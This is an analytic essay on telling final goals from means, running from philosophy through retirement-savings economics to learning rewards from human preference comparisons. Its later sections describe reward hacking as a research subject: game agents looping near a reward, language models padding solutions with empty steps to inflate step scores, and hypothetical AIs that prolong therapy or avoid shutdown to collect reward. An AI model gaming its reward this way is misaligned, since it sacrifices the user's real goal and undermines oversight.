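The best reply to Dewey is that you can change your plans without changing what you want for its own sake. *Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism* argues that some apparent disputes about whether a final end is rational are about other questions, such as what is a means to it or a part of it. Lamb's villagers want houses as well as pork. Suppose the worker gets a reward of 10 for bread and −3 for each day at her job, with no discounting. If a loaf costs one day's wages, buying it leaves her with 10 − 3 = 7. If the price rises to four days' wages, she would get 10 − 12 = −2, so she goes without. She has learned what bread costs and stopped pursuing it, but her reward function hasn't changed.

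If this reply is right, she should go back to buying bread when the price falls, but if she has come to want something else, she won't. Both things happen, so Dewey is right about some revisions and his critics are right about others. The reply is less convincing if its defenders insist that every change of mind must come from a deeper end the person already had. They can always invent such an end, but they will have no more evidence for it than the sceptic had for an unspecified end beyond bread.

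The worker can have final goals even if they change, since she can want bread for its own sake today and stop tomorrow. Dewey has a better case against the assumption that a person keeps the same final goals throughout her life, and the miser's case also counts against it.

### Running the tests on what someone does

An observer can run several of these tests by offering choices: he can remove a result of having money, offer a substitute for the coat, or give the golfer a shortcut. As with the free bread, the person has to believe the offer, and the observer can remove only the results he has thought of.

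Psychologists have run a version of the dependence test on rats. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food, then made some of them ill after eating it, so that they no longer wanted it. When these rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the food. Their pressing had depended on wanting the food. Adams (1982) found that rats with much more training kept pressing at about the same rate even after the food had made them ill.

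Psychologists usually say that the second group's lever-pressing had become a habit, and it would be odd to say that the group had come to want it for its own sake. So someone who carries on after her old reason has gone may have a new final goal, or may just be acting from habit. An observer can try to tell which by blocking her usual way of acting. A habit is tied to a particular action, whereas someone who wants a thing will look for another way to get it. A miser who moves his savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, for example, isn't acting from habit alone.

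Other beliefs are hard to change on purpose. Nobody is going to convince the worker that bread doesn't fill her stomach, so an observer would do better to ask her whether her desire rests on that belief. According to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves, but they often get confused about means and ends in abstract discussions. So she will probably give a better answer to "would you still go to work if the bakery closed?" than to "is money one of your terminal values?" Schroeder's test needs measurements from inside the brain that separate reward from expectation.

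In at least one case, no offer would help. A woman might buy bread every day because she believes that it pleases her god, and no evidence or argument could shake her faith. She could behave in every circumstance exactly like another woman who wants to buy bread for its own sake. An observer who could follow her reasoning might see that she buys it for her god. If facts about the agent decide which goals are final, he would be right to call buying bread a means. Someone who thinks that behaviour decides this would have to say that there is no difference between the two women for the observer to find.

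## A test case: why retired people keep their wealth

Economists have worked on a practical version of this problem for decades. In their standard model, the life-cycle model, people save while they work so they can spend in retirement. But many retired people run down their savings slowly, and some leave large sums when they die. They may want their children to have the money, they may be keeping it in case they need years of expensive care, or, like Mill's miser, they may want it for its own sake.

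### One decision that fits several motives

Suppose a woman retires with $200,000 and has to decide how much to spend now. There is a one-in-five chance that she will later need care, which will use up everything she has kept. Otherwise, the money will go to her children when she dies. If she spends c and keeps s, her total value is:

log(c) + (w + 0.2k + 0.8b) × log(s)

Here w is how much she cares about having wealth, k is how much she cares about paying for good care if she needs it, and b is how much she cares about what her children inherit. If the sum in brackets is 1, she does best by keeping half her money. An observer who sees her keep $100,000 can work out that the sum is 1, but not how much each motive contributes to it.

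Suppose someone offers her two locked accounts. A dollar in the care account pays five dollars if she needs care and nothing otherwise. A dollar in the family account pays her children $1.25 if she doesn't need care and nothing otherwise. These are fair odds, and I assume that locked money doesn't satisfy a wish to have wealth.

| What she cares about | Keeps | In the care account | In the family account | Unlocked |
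|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having wealth (w = 1) | $100,000 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Care (k = 5) | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Her children (b = 1.25) | $100,000 | 0 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Care and her children (k = 3, b = 0.5) | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 0 |

Nobody sells exactly these accounts, so economists have looked for real or imagined choices that do a similar job.

### Money kept for care often goes to the children

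The woman who saves only for care she may need gives no weight to leaving her children money, but four times out of five they inherit $100,000. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2002), in *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, compare such savings to traveller's cheques, which people take on holiday just in case and usually bring home.

Dynan and colleagues built a model with two periods, ages 30 to 60 and 60 to 90. Households have an 18% chance of dying before the second period. Those that survive have a 20% chance of medical costs equal to 13% of their income, and their income may turn out to be 25% above or below average. The researchers then added a strong bequest motive, large enough on its own to produce bequests of six times annual earnings. A negative saving rate means a household spends more than its income.

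| What the model includes | Saving rate when young | Saving rate when old |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain lifespan only | 10.0% | −11.3% |
| Uncertain income and medical costs as well | 14.0% | −3.6% |
| A bequest motive as well | 15.2% | 0.6% |

The bequest motive adds only 1.2 percentage points to saving by the young. Households save mainly in case something goes badly wrong, which would leave them nothing to bequeath. If things go well, the savings are still there for their heirs.

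This could explain why people seem to contradict themselves in surveys. In 1998, close to half of American households said leaving an inheritance was important, but only 8% mentioned their children or estate when listing up to five reasons for saving. A household in the model could sincerely give both answers, because it values leaving a bequest but would save nearly as much if it didn't. For the same reason, Dynan and colleagues expect that a tax confiscating all bequests would change saving only modestly, except among the very wealthy. That small response wouldn't show that people didn't care about their heirs. Dynan and colleagues conclude that nobody can divide a household's wealth in advance into a part for old age and a part for heirs, because each dollar can serve both purposes.

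Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007) point out in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* that people can spend their savings on care without having saved for it, just as they can leave bequests they never planned. Medicaid, the American programme that pays for care for people with little money, doesn't help an unmarried person until she has spent nearly everything. A woman who saves only for her children, and would be happy with public care, may therefore still spend all her savings on a nursing home. How the money was eventually used doesn't show why she kept it.

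### When wealth is in the equation

It is harder to explain why the very rich keep their wealth by the cost of care. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, found that wealth in the top 1% of American households doesn't noticeably fall in old age. These households also held little of it in annuities, which pay an income for life and leave nothing to heirs. If the value of a home is counted as an annuity, the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities, and the richest 1% held 10%.

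Only 4% of the richest households named leaving money to heirs among their five main reasons for saving, although it is an obvious explanation for why retired people keep their wealth. Among wealthy old people without children, essentially none said they usually spent more than their income. The surveys included few such people, so this is weak evidence by itself.

Carroll therefore adds a term for wealth to the person's utility function, which represents how much she wants each outcome:

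total utility = u(consumption) + v(wealth left at the end)

If the appeal of more consumption fades faster than the appeal of more wealth, people save a larger share as they get richer. Carroll says the equation describes equally well someone who enjoys having wealth and someone who enjoys leaving it to others. He also considers people who want power, status or a charitable foundation, or who treat money as a way of keeping score in business. He argues that these motives are psychologically different but have almost the same implications for saving. Someone who wants wealth for power wants it as a means, but because the model doesn't include power, it gives wealth its own utility.

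Carroll takes seriously the economist Joan Robinson's complaint that one can invent a utility function to justify any behaviour. He replies with other evidence, mostly what rich people have said about themselves. These quotations support the idea that something about having wealth appeals to rich people, but the people quoted disagree about what. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt said the game was what mattered, while the financier James Stillman said he and his colleagues were after power.

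The model in *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* puts wealth in the utility function and contains the life-cycle and bequest models as special cases. It can therefore fit savings records at least as well as either of them, even if nobody values wealth for its own sake.

A large bequest isn't good evidence of a bequest motive either. Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, argues that people who enjoy holding wealth save more and so end up giving more in the long run. The timing of gifts might be more informative. A parent who saves only for her children could help them while they are young, whereas someone who enjoys having the money would hold on to it, as would someone saving to pay for care. Ameriks and colleagues note that many wealthy households don't make lifetime gifts that would reduce their taxes, which fits both enjoying wealth and saving for care.

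### Medical costs and imagined choices

Mariacristina De Nardi, Eric French and John Jones studied whether medical costs could explain why single retired people spend their wealth slowly. In a 2006 draft, which Ameriks and colleagues describe, they used records that followed old people over several years to estimate out-of-pocket medical costs by age, income and health. A sick 95-year-old woman at the 80th percentile of income could expect to pay $16,000 a year, compared with $2,700 for one at the 20th. A life-cycle model that included these risks matched people's slow spending without any bequest motive.

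The match depended on assuming that people would strongly dislike running out of money and relying on public care. Ameriks and colleagues complained that there was little hard evidence for this. Other economists had assumed the opposite, that public care was as good as private care, to explain why so few people insured themselves against the cost of care. So Ameriks and colleagues let the strength of the dislike take any value, and tried to measure it alongside the bequest motive.

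They surveyed people about imagined situations to learn what they couldn't infer from people's saving. They then estimated their model from the answers and data on actual behaviour. In the 2007 draft of the study, published in revised form in 2011, they found strong bequest motives well into the middle class. They also found that many people disliked the idea of relying on Medicaid, although substantial minorities either hardly minded or minded very much.

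Ameriks and colleagues estimate that people without children dislike public care more than parents do, perhaps because they have no family to fall back on. They may therefore save as much as parents, but for a different reason. This could explain why the economist Michael Hurd found that retired households with and without children ran down their wealth at about the same pace. Many economists had taken his finding as evidence against bequest motives, since people without children should have less reason to leave money.

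The method relies on people knowing what they would do, though Ameriks and colleagues thought the answers consistent and believable. The results also depend on what each option means to the person choosing it. Someone who sets money aside for care may mainly want to spare her daughter from looking after her. For simplicity, the model leaves out care by children, so her choice would count as a wish for private care.

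### What insurance purchases add

Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, used real choices instead. Long-term care insurance, like the locked care account, pays some of the cost if the buyer needs care. It should appeal strongly to someone who keeps her wealth only because she fears those costs, since it would free her to spend more. Someone who is also happy to leave money behind has less reason to buy it, because she gives up less by saving.

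Lockwood studied 3,386 single retired Americans aged 65 and over, using surveys from 1998 to 2008. He looked for one set of preferences that would reproduce how their wealth changed and how many of them had insurance. If he fitted only the wealth of the median retiree, the model did about as well without a bequest motive as with one. Adding insurance separated them:

| | Share with care insurance |
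|---|---|
| Actual retirees | 5.6% |
| Model with a bequest motive | 4.3% |
| No bequest motive, fitted to all the data | 15.3% |
| No bequest motive, fitted only to median wealth | 40.1% |

Lockwood gives the example of a healthy 67-year-old woman with $200,000 and an income of $20,000. If she saves as much as people like her do but has no bequest motive, she should be willing to pay $97,700 just for the right to buy the insurance at its usual price. Without the insurance, she will leave an average of $103,600 to heirs she isn't saving for. With the bequest motive he estimates, she would have to be paid about $7,400 to take the insurance.

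In that estimate, bequests are a luxury. For someone dividing a sum between her own consumption and an immediate bequest, it works out as:

bequest = 0.96 × (wealth − $17,100), or zero if she has less than $17,100

With $50,000, she would leave about $31,600. The full model is more complicated because she doesn't know how long she will live or what care she will need.

Lockwood also checked the model against the share of people who buy annuities, which he hadn't used to fit it. The version with a bequest motive predicted 6.1%, close to the actual 7.1%, while the version without one that fitted median wealth predicted 33.8%. This is good evidence that something in people's preferences makes leftover wealth less of a waste to them. However, a standard statistical test would still reject the model with bequests at the 5% level.

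Lockwood argues that mistakes can't easily explain his result, because people who were short-sighted or underestimated the cost of care would buy less insurance but also save less. That seems right for mistakes that affect both decisions. But someone might save carefully and never get round to looking at insurance. If six in seven of the would-be buyers in the last row of the table did this, ownership would fall from 40.1% to about 5.7%, even without a bequest motive.

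This wouldn't explain Lockwood's other evidence. Middle-class retirees have the most reason to save for care, because Medicaid protects the poor and the rich can afford the bills. Yet they save too little, relative to both the rich and the poor, for care to be the main reason retirees save. The model without bequests therefore fails on wealth data alone, once he includes people at different levels of wealth. But he assumes that these people have the same underlying preferences. If the rich were more cautious, the comparison would be weaker evidence.

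### Where the estimates disagree

In 2016, De Nardi, French and Jones added data on who received Medicaid and, according to Lockwood, concluded that bequest motives play an important role. He describes their new estimate as broadly similar to his own, and their 2010 estimate, made without those data, as weaker.

Lockwood also ranks the bequest motive he estimates as weaker than the one Ameriks and colleagues published in 2011, while some other economists reverse the order. Both rankings may be reasonable, because a bequest motive can be strong in more than one way. Under one estimate, people may start leaving money at a lower level of wealth, while under another they may leave a larger share of their wealth above a higher threshold.

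*Resolving the Annuity Puzzle* (Shapiro, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) warns that small changes in a model can radically change the preferences it implies. When Lockwood assumed that people were more patient, his estimate of their risk aversion fell from 4.5 to 2.0, but his estimate of the bequest motive changed little.

In the most recent of these studies, *Longevity, Health and Housing Risks Management in Retirement*, Michaud and St-Amour (2026) use a survey experiment to ask why Canadian households show so little interest in annuities, care insurance and loans against their homes. They find that bequest motives are one factor among several. People are also very averse to risk, don't regard other assets as a good substitute for housing, and put much less value on years when they might be disabled. Michaud and St-Amour attribute the remaining lack of interest to inertia and poor information.

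This differs from the American studies in two ways. First, if people care much less about their lives once they are disabled, they have less reason to keep money for care, whereas Ameriks and colleagues found that many people were anxious to avoid public care. Differences between the countries' care systems may explain some of this. Second, if inertia keeps people from buying insurance, low sales are weaker evidence for a bequest motive than Lockwood's model implies.

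### What the economist has to assume

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that in models where people choose repeatedly from a list of options, even unlimited records of their choices don't determine how much they like each option. To work that out, the economist also has to specify how much people discount the future, how the passing influences she can't observe are distributed, and how much people like one reference option, both now and later.

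The choice of reference option, whose reward is set to 0, can determine which goal is final. If the economist gives resting and keeping the money a reward of 0, the worker's choices imply that she is working for bread. If the economist instead gives resting and buying bread a reward of 0, the same choices imply that she is working for payday. Cao and colleagues later described the same freedom for machine learning. Similarly, an economist who assumes that nobody gets anything from merely keeping money rules out the possibility that some people are misers.

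Researchers who study retired people usually make these assumptions when they choose a formula. In Lockwood's formula, people get utility from consumption while they are alive and from whatever wealth is left when they die. The formula has no term for enjoying wealth in the meantime, so he could not have learned from his data that people do.

Records that stop too early cause another problem. Lockwood's records cover ten years, and about a third of his retirees were still alive at the end. Economists could use the early years to work out what people expected later if every year were like the last, but a woman of 80 knows that being 95 will be different. The value she places on her remaining wealth depends on years that aren't in the records.

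In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller (2020) show that when people's plans extend beyond the data and their circumstances change over time, their choices don't determine their utilities. An economist can still predict how people would respond to a temporary change in what an option is worth to them, such as a one-year tax on withdrawals. She generally can't predict what they would do if a new treatment changed their chances of needing care, unless the model has a special structure and she already knows some of the utilities.

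Carroll mentions a study of working people, by Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Jonathan Parker, that uses a single function for the utility of the last part of life. He notes that this function is mathematically very similar to his own function for bequests. Someone who saw only the equations couldn't tell whether these people wanted to spend their wealth in retirement, leave it to their children or simply have it.

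### Motives that nobody wrote down

Insurance purchases and imagined choices narrowed the possible explanations. Savings records were consistent with a model in which the typical retiree keeps money only for her own future needs, but Lockwood's insurance data are strong evidence against it. Those who think behaviour decides which goals are final predicted this kind of progress, although it also required assumptions about how people plan.

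But the bequest motive in Lockwood's model is a term for the value of wealth held at death, and several goals could produce it. A woman who liked having wealth would also lose less by saving it, and would have less reason to insure. Among people without children who answered the question in Lockwood's source survey, more than half said that leaving an inheritance was somewhat or very important, so the term can't stand only for love of one's children.

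Even an intended bequest may be a means to another goal. Some economists have proposed that parents use the prospect of an inheritance to get attention and help from their children. To test this, an economist might check whether a mother rewrites her will when her children stop visiting. The savings and insurance records would not show this, and an economist would think to look at wills only after suspecting that the bequest served another goal.

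## What goes wrong when a means is learned as an end

An economist who only wants to predict how much a mother will save next year doesn't need to know whether she is saving for her children's sake or to make sure they visit her. Her financial adviser may need to know, because if she wants the visits, a flat near her children could serve her better than a larger estate.

### Three uses of an inferred goal

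A learner might use an inferred goal to predict what someone will do in a familiar setting, to act for her in a changed one, or to offer her a substitute for the means she uses now. Ambiguity about which goal is final can cause errors in all of these uses except prediction in the familiar setting.

The bread and payday hypotheses both predict that the worker goes to work 71% of the time and buys bread 73% of the time, so a baker can use either to decide how many loaves to make. But suppose a helper brings the worker a loaf one morning so that she can skip work. Like the bakery's free bread, this suits her if bread is her final goal. If payday is her final goal, the helper has replaced the payday she wanted with a loaf that is worth nothing to her.

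In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans described someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers he enjoys boring tasks predicts his actions correctly 99% of the time. But if the setting changes and a short-cut to the goal appears, the learner will predict that he ignores it, and an assistant relying on the learner might never tell him about the short-cut.

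In this example the last day distinguishes the two explanations, but the learner may still choose the wrong one. A learner that accounts for the goal but makes small mistakes about how the tasks lead to it could predict correctly less than 99% of the time. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that knowing the real goal should also help to predict details, such as how he does each task. They answer that language models built around grammar had predicted text less well than simpler models that ignored it. This shows that a truer explanation can give worse predictions, but not how often that happens with goals.

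The learner may also have no data from day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that online services have many short records of different people and few long records of one person. Even the long records have gaps, and services mostly record means. For example, a service may record a student reading Wikipedia for a class but miss the exam she passes and the internship she gets as a result.

They also doubt that good predictions in every setting would be enough. Their example is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. A learner that models him as valuing smoking will predict his behaviour well in many circumstances, but could still be wrong to offer him cigarettes. Like the overtrained rats, Bob may keep doing something he doesn't want for its own sake.

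### Choosing between short clips

AI systems often learn goals from a person's choices between two short stretches of behaviour, which I'll call clips. The learner looks for a reward function that makes her choices likely. For this it needs a choice model, which gives each clip a score and turns the difference into a probability:

P(she picks clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Marklund and Van Roy compare three possible scores for a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T:

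- **Partial return** adds up the rewards within the clip: r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1).
- **Cumulative advantage** adds up how good each action was compared with the best one available: A(s₀, a₀) + … + A(s_T−1, a_T−1). The advantage A(s, a) is the action value minus the value of the state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for a worse one.
- **Bootstrapped return** is the partial return plus V(s_T), the future reward that the person expects from the clip's last state, whether or not she is right.

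Their treasure grid shows how the scores differ. Suppose the grid is a row of nine squares with treasure worth 20 points on the far right. The robot starts on the second square from the left and loses 1 point with each step. One clip shows it taking one step left, and the other shows it taking two steps right. One viewer knows the grid has an edge, while the other wrongly thinks it wraps around.

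| Score | Knows the edge: left | Knows the edge: right | Thinks it wraps: left | Thinks it wraps: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 11 | 13 | 18 | 14 |

Partial return predicts that both viewers will tend to prefer the step left, simply because that clip is shorter. The other two scores predict that each viewer will prefer the clip she thinks leaves the robot better placed. These two scores also give the same probabilities for each viewer's choices, because on both scores the gap between left and right is 2 for the first viewer and 4 for the second.

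Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return differ in how the learner explains the second viewer's choice. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage works out the values from its own correct map, so it has to interpret her mistake as a wish for something on the left. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return estimates her expectations separately from her rewards, so it can attribute the choice to what she expects.

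Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested how people choose between clips of a delivery game. They taught people the game, in which a van pays for each square it crosses, gains $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep. The researchers had set these rewards, so they knew what a learner ought to find. They collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who understood the game. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects. A model based on cumulative advantage typically gave people's choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for one based on partial return and 50% for guessing.

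That gap is small, and both models led to nearly ideal driving when they had enough choices to learn from. But Knox and colleagues had added a second batch of clips to help the partial-return learner. Without those clips, the learner did worse than a van moving at random.

More recent papers also account for what people expect. *SP3O* (2026) notes that someone may prefer one of two clips with equal partial returns because of where it ends. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a chatbot's answer by comparing it with better answers they can imagine, which makes regret, the negative of cumulative advantage, the natural score. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), one can derive the main method for fine-tuning language models from either partial return or regret. So the training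 method doesn't settle which of the two people's choices reflected.

### Learning value in place of reward

Marklund and colleagues prove that when people choose by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return, the reward it learns for each state can be the state's value, up to an added constant. This holds when people compare single steps, both steps in a pair start from the same state, and the learner adds the rewards of a step's start and end states. It also requires unlimited comparisons that link all the states together.

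The proof compares two steps that start in the same state, so the reward there cancels out. The person's choice then depends only on the difference in value between the two states she could arrive in, and the learner's prediction depends only on the difference in reward between them. To match her choices, the learner has to make the differences in reward equal to the differences in value. It then predicts her choices perfectly, so it can't detect the mistake from the data.

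*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the related criticism that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's overall preferences, not the rewards that helped produce them.

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Whenever it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward. After the goal it always returns to the common state.

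Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01 and the goal's reward is 100. The best policy always tries to move on. It spends an average of 100 turns in the common state, one at the step and one at the goal, so it earns (−1 + 100) / 102 = 0.97 per turn.

This example uses relative values, which count future rewards above or below that average. I've set the common state's value to 0 in each column.

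| State | True reward | Reward learned by assuming partial return | Reward learned by treating choices as evidence of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step | −1 | 97.06 | −1 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | 100 |

The learner in the last column assumes that the choices reveal values and works backwards to the rewards, using what it knows about how each state leads to the next. Both learners predict that the person will choose moving to the goal over staying at the step 88% of the time. They fit the same data equally well, but because they use different choice models, they disagree about which goals are final: one concludes that she dislikes the step and the other that she wants it almost as much as the goal.

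A learner that assumes bootstrapped return and doesn't know how the environment works would learn the values from these comparisons but find that the data don't determine the rewards, so it would reach neither conclusion. To learn the rewards, it needs other comparisons, such as longer clips or clips with different starting points.

### How small a mistake is enough

The partial-return learner does no harm as long as it only predicts more choices of the same kind. Problems arise when a system tries to maximise the learned reward.

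A much smaller mistake would have the same result. Suppose the learner gets every reward right except the one for the step, which it puts at 5 instead of −1. Staying at the step then seems to earn 5 per turn, while moving on seems to earn an average of (5 + 100) / 102 = 1.03, so the system stays at the step for ever. Its true average is −1 per turn, the worst any policy can do.

Any reward above about 0.99 for the step causes this, even though the goal's reward is 100. If the step's reward is x, staying earns x per turn and moving on earns (x + 100) / 102 per turn, and the two are equal when x is about 0.99.

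Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals:

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

With these numbers, β only has to be slightly above 2%. More generally, they prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the system gets stuck at the step if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

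### When this causes harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of an environment that make it sensitive to this mistake:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

In the example, the agent can stay at the step indefinitely, but if it goes to the goal it must wait a long time before it can return. If the chance of leaving the common state were 0.5, the best policy would average 24.75 per turn, and the learner could treat the step as worth up to about 33 without changing what the system does. A learner that fully replaced reward with value would still fail, because it would treat the step as worth 49.5.

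The result also depends on how the learner rewards the means. The worker's money has a value of 10. If an assistant records this as a reward of 10 for every day she keeps it, keeping the money for ever seems to be worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, while buying bread seems to be worth only 10, so the assistant will never let her spend it. The payday hypothesis also puts the reward on a means, but it subtracts 1 for every day she keeps the money, so an assistant using it would buy the bread. Potential shaping is safe in the original setting because it includes this deduction, which the first assistant leaves out.

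For the same reason, a learner can mistake advantage for reward and still find the best policy. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this result. In the three-state example, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying at the step has an advantage of −1.97, so a system that collects advantage won't stay. Learned advantages are only approximate, though. According to Marklund and colleagues, a 2024 study by Knox and others found that systems trained on such approximations did poorly in a set of tasks that end. This could happen if the learner gives some repeatable action an advantage slightly above 0, so that the system repeats it instead of finishing.

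Reward functions learned from people have led to similar behaviour in video games. Marklund and colleagues describe agents that Ibarz and others trained in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function gave it credit for getting close, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent kept moving back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the reward function had a separate flaw and also gave credit for near misses.

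Their other cases are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats a patient who washes his hands compulsively, partly by asking him to wait a minute before washing, then longer. If the therapist is rewarded for each short delay, it gets more reward by asking for one-minute delays forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient stops coming. In another, a user wants a system to shut down. If the system is rewarded for each step towards shutting down, it could get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

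These cases have both listed features, but they go beyond what Marklund and colleagues have proved. Their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real reward functions.

### Rewarding steps in language models

Researchers have seen a similar failure when they train language models to solve mathematical problems. Some reward the model only for a correct final answer. Others also use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the solution.

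*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained with step scores as well as a reward for correct answers did worse than one trained on correct answers alone. The model trained with step scores learned to add steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some of them just a single word or an emoji. In one solution, a step containing the word "nothing" scored 0.13, and enough steps like it brought the solution's total to 146.

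One proposed remedy is to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. A hundred needless steps that each score 0.9 add 90 to the total when the scores themselves are summed, but nothing when the differences are summed. This works much like potential-based reward shaping. The remedy made training more stable in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also found that adding up step scores caused training to collapse. Their model learned to write preliminary thinking that scored well, without solving the problem. They got better results by scoring a solution by its worst step, because adding a good step then can't raise the score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that several other studies found unnecessary steps or suspiciously few, with no improvement in the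 answers.

These experiments are good evidence that rewarding steps can make a system neglect the result. They are weaker evidence about inferring human goals, because the scores were judgements of whether each step was correct, and the researchers already knew they wanted correct answers. The models were also much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

### Separating goals from expectations

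Marklund and Van Roy propose that learners should assume bootstrapped return and estimate the person's rewards and expectations together. Their Alignment Theorem shows when this recovers her goals. It rests on two axioms:

1. Some reward function ranks possible futures as she does. These futures never end and may involve chance.
2. She has some picture of how things go on after a clip ends, and she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future that she imagines following from it. In her picture, the starting point makes no lasting difference to how often each state occurs.

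By the theorem, if both axioms hold, there is a pair of functions r and V whose bootstrapped returns rank all clips as she does, and in any such pair, r ranks possible futures as she does. So the learner only needs to find a pair that fits. It doesn't have to know what she believes, and her beliefs can be wrong.

Asking the worker to compare two clips can reveal her final goal, which watching her could not. In one clip, she starts with no money, works and gets paid. In the other, she starts with that amount and keeps it. Both end with her having the same money, so whatever she hopes to do with it cancels out. If bread is her final goal, she should pick each clip half the time. If payday is, the rewards are 9 and −1, and she should pick the first nearly every time. Her ordinary choices could never show this difference, because she doesn't choose whether she starts the day with money. The comparison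 also avoids the earlier problem that, when asked whether she would like a day's wages, she would think about what they could buy.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a small grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place.

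That might not be accurate enough. In the three-state example, rewards run from −1 to 100, so an error of 0.1 on the same scale would be about 10. Overestimating the step's reward by 2 is enough to trap the system there.

The method is also safer than the alternatives if the learner is wrong about how people choose. If people choose by partial return, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return can still get the rewards right by setting V to 0 everywhere. But if people choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs about the environment, all three kinds of learner can get people's goals wrong.

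Someone who judges clips only by the rewards in them violates the second axiom, because she isn't imagining any future. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this problem by adding a fictitious state to the model, where nothing that happens matters to her, and assuming she expects every clip to lead there. They add the state so that the theorem applies, and nobody has to observe it. The sceptic similarly added an unobserved dinner after the bread.

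The dinner is still a problem for this method. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that defining rewards on observed states is a strong assumption, though they think it should be possible to relax it. Suppose the worker compares two clips that both end the next morning with her out of money. In one she starts with bread, and in the other she starts with nothing and rests. She prefers the first because she assumes she shared the bread with her friends that evening. The clips end in the same state, so the learner can't attribute her preference to what she expects afterwards. Dinner isn't on its list of states, so it assigns the reward to bread.
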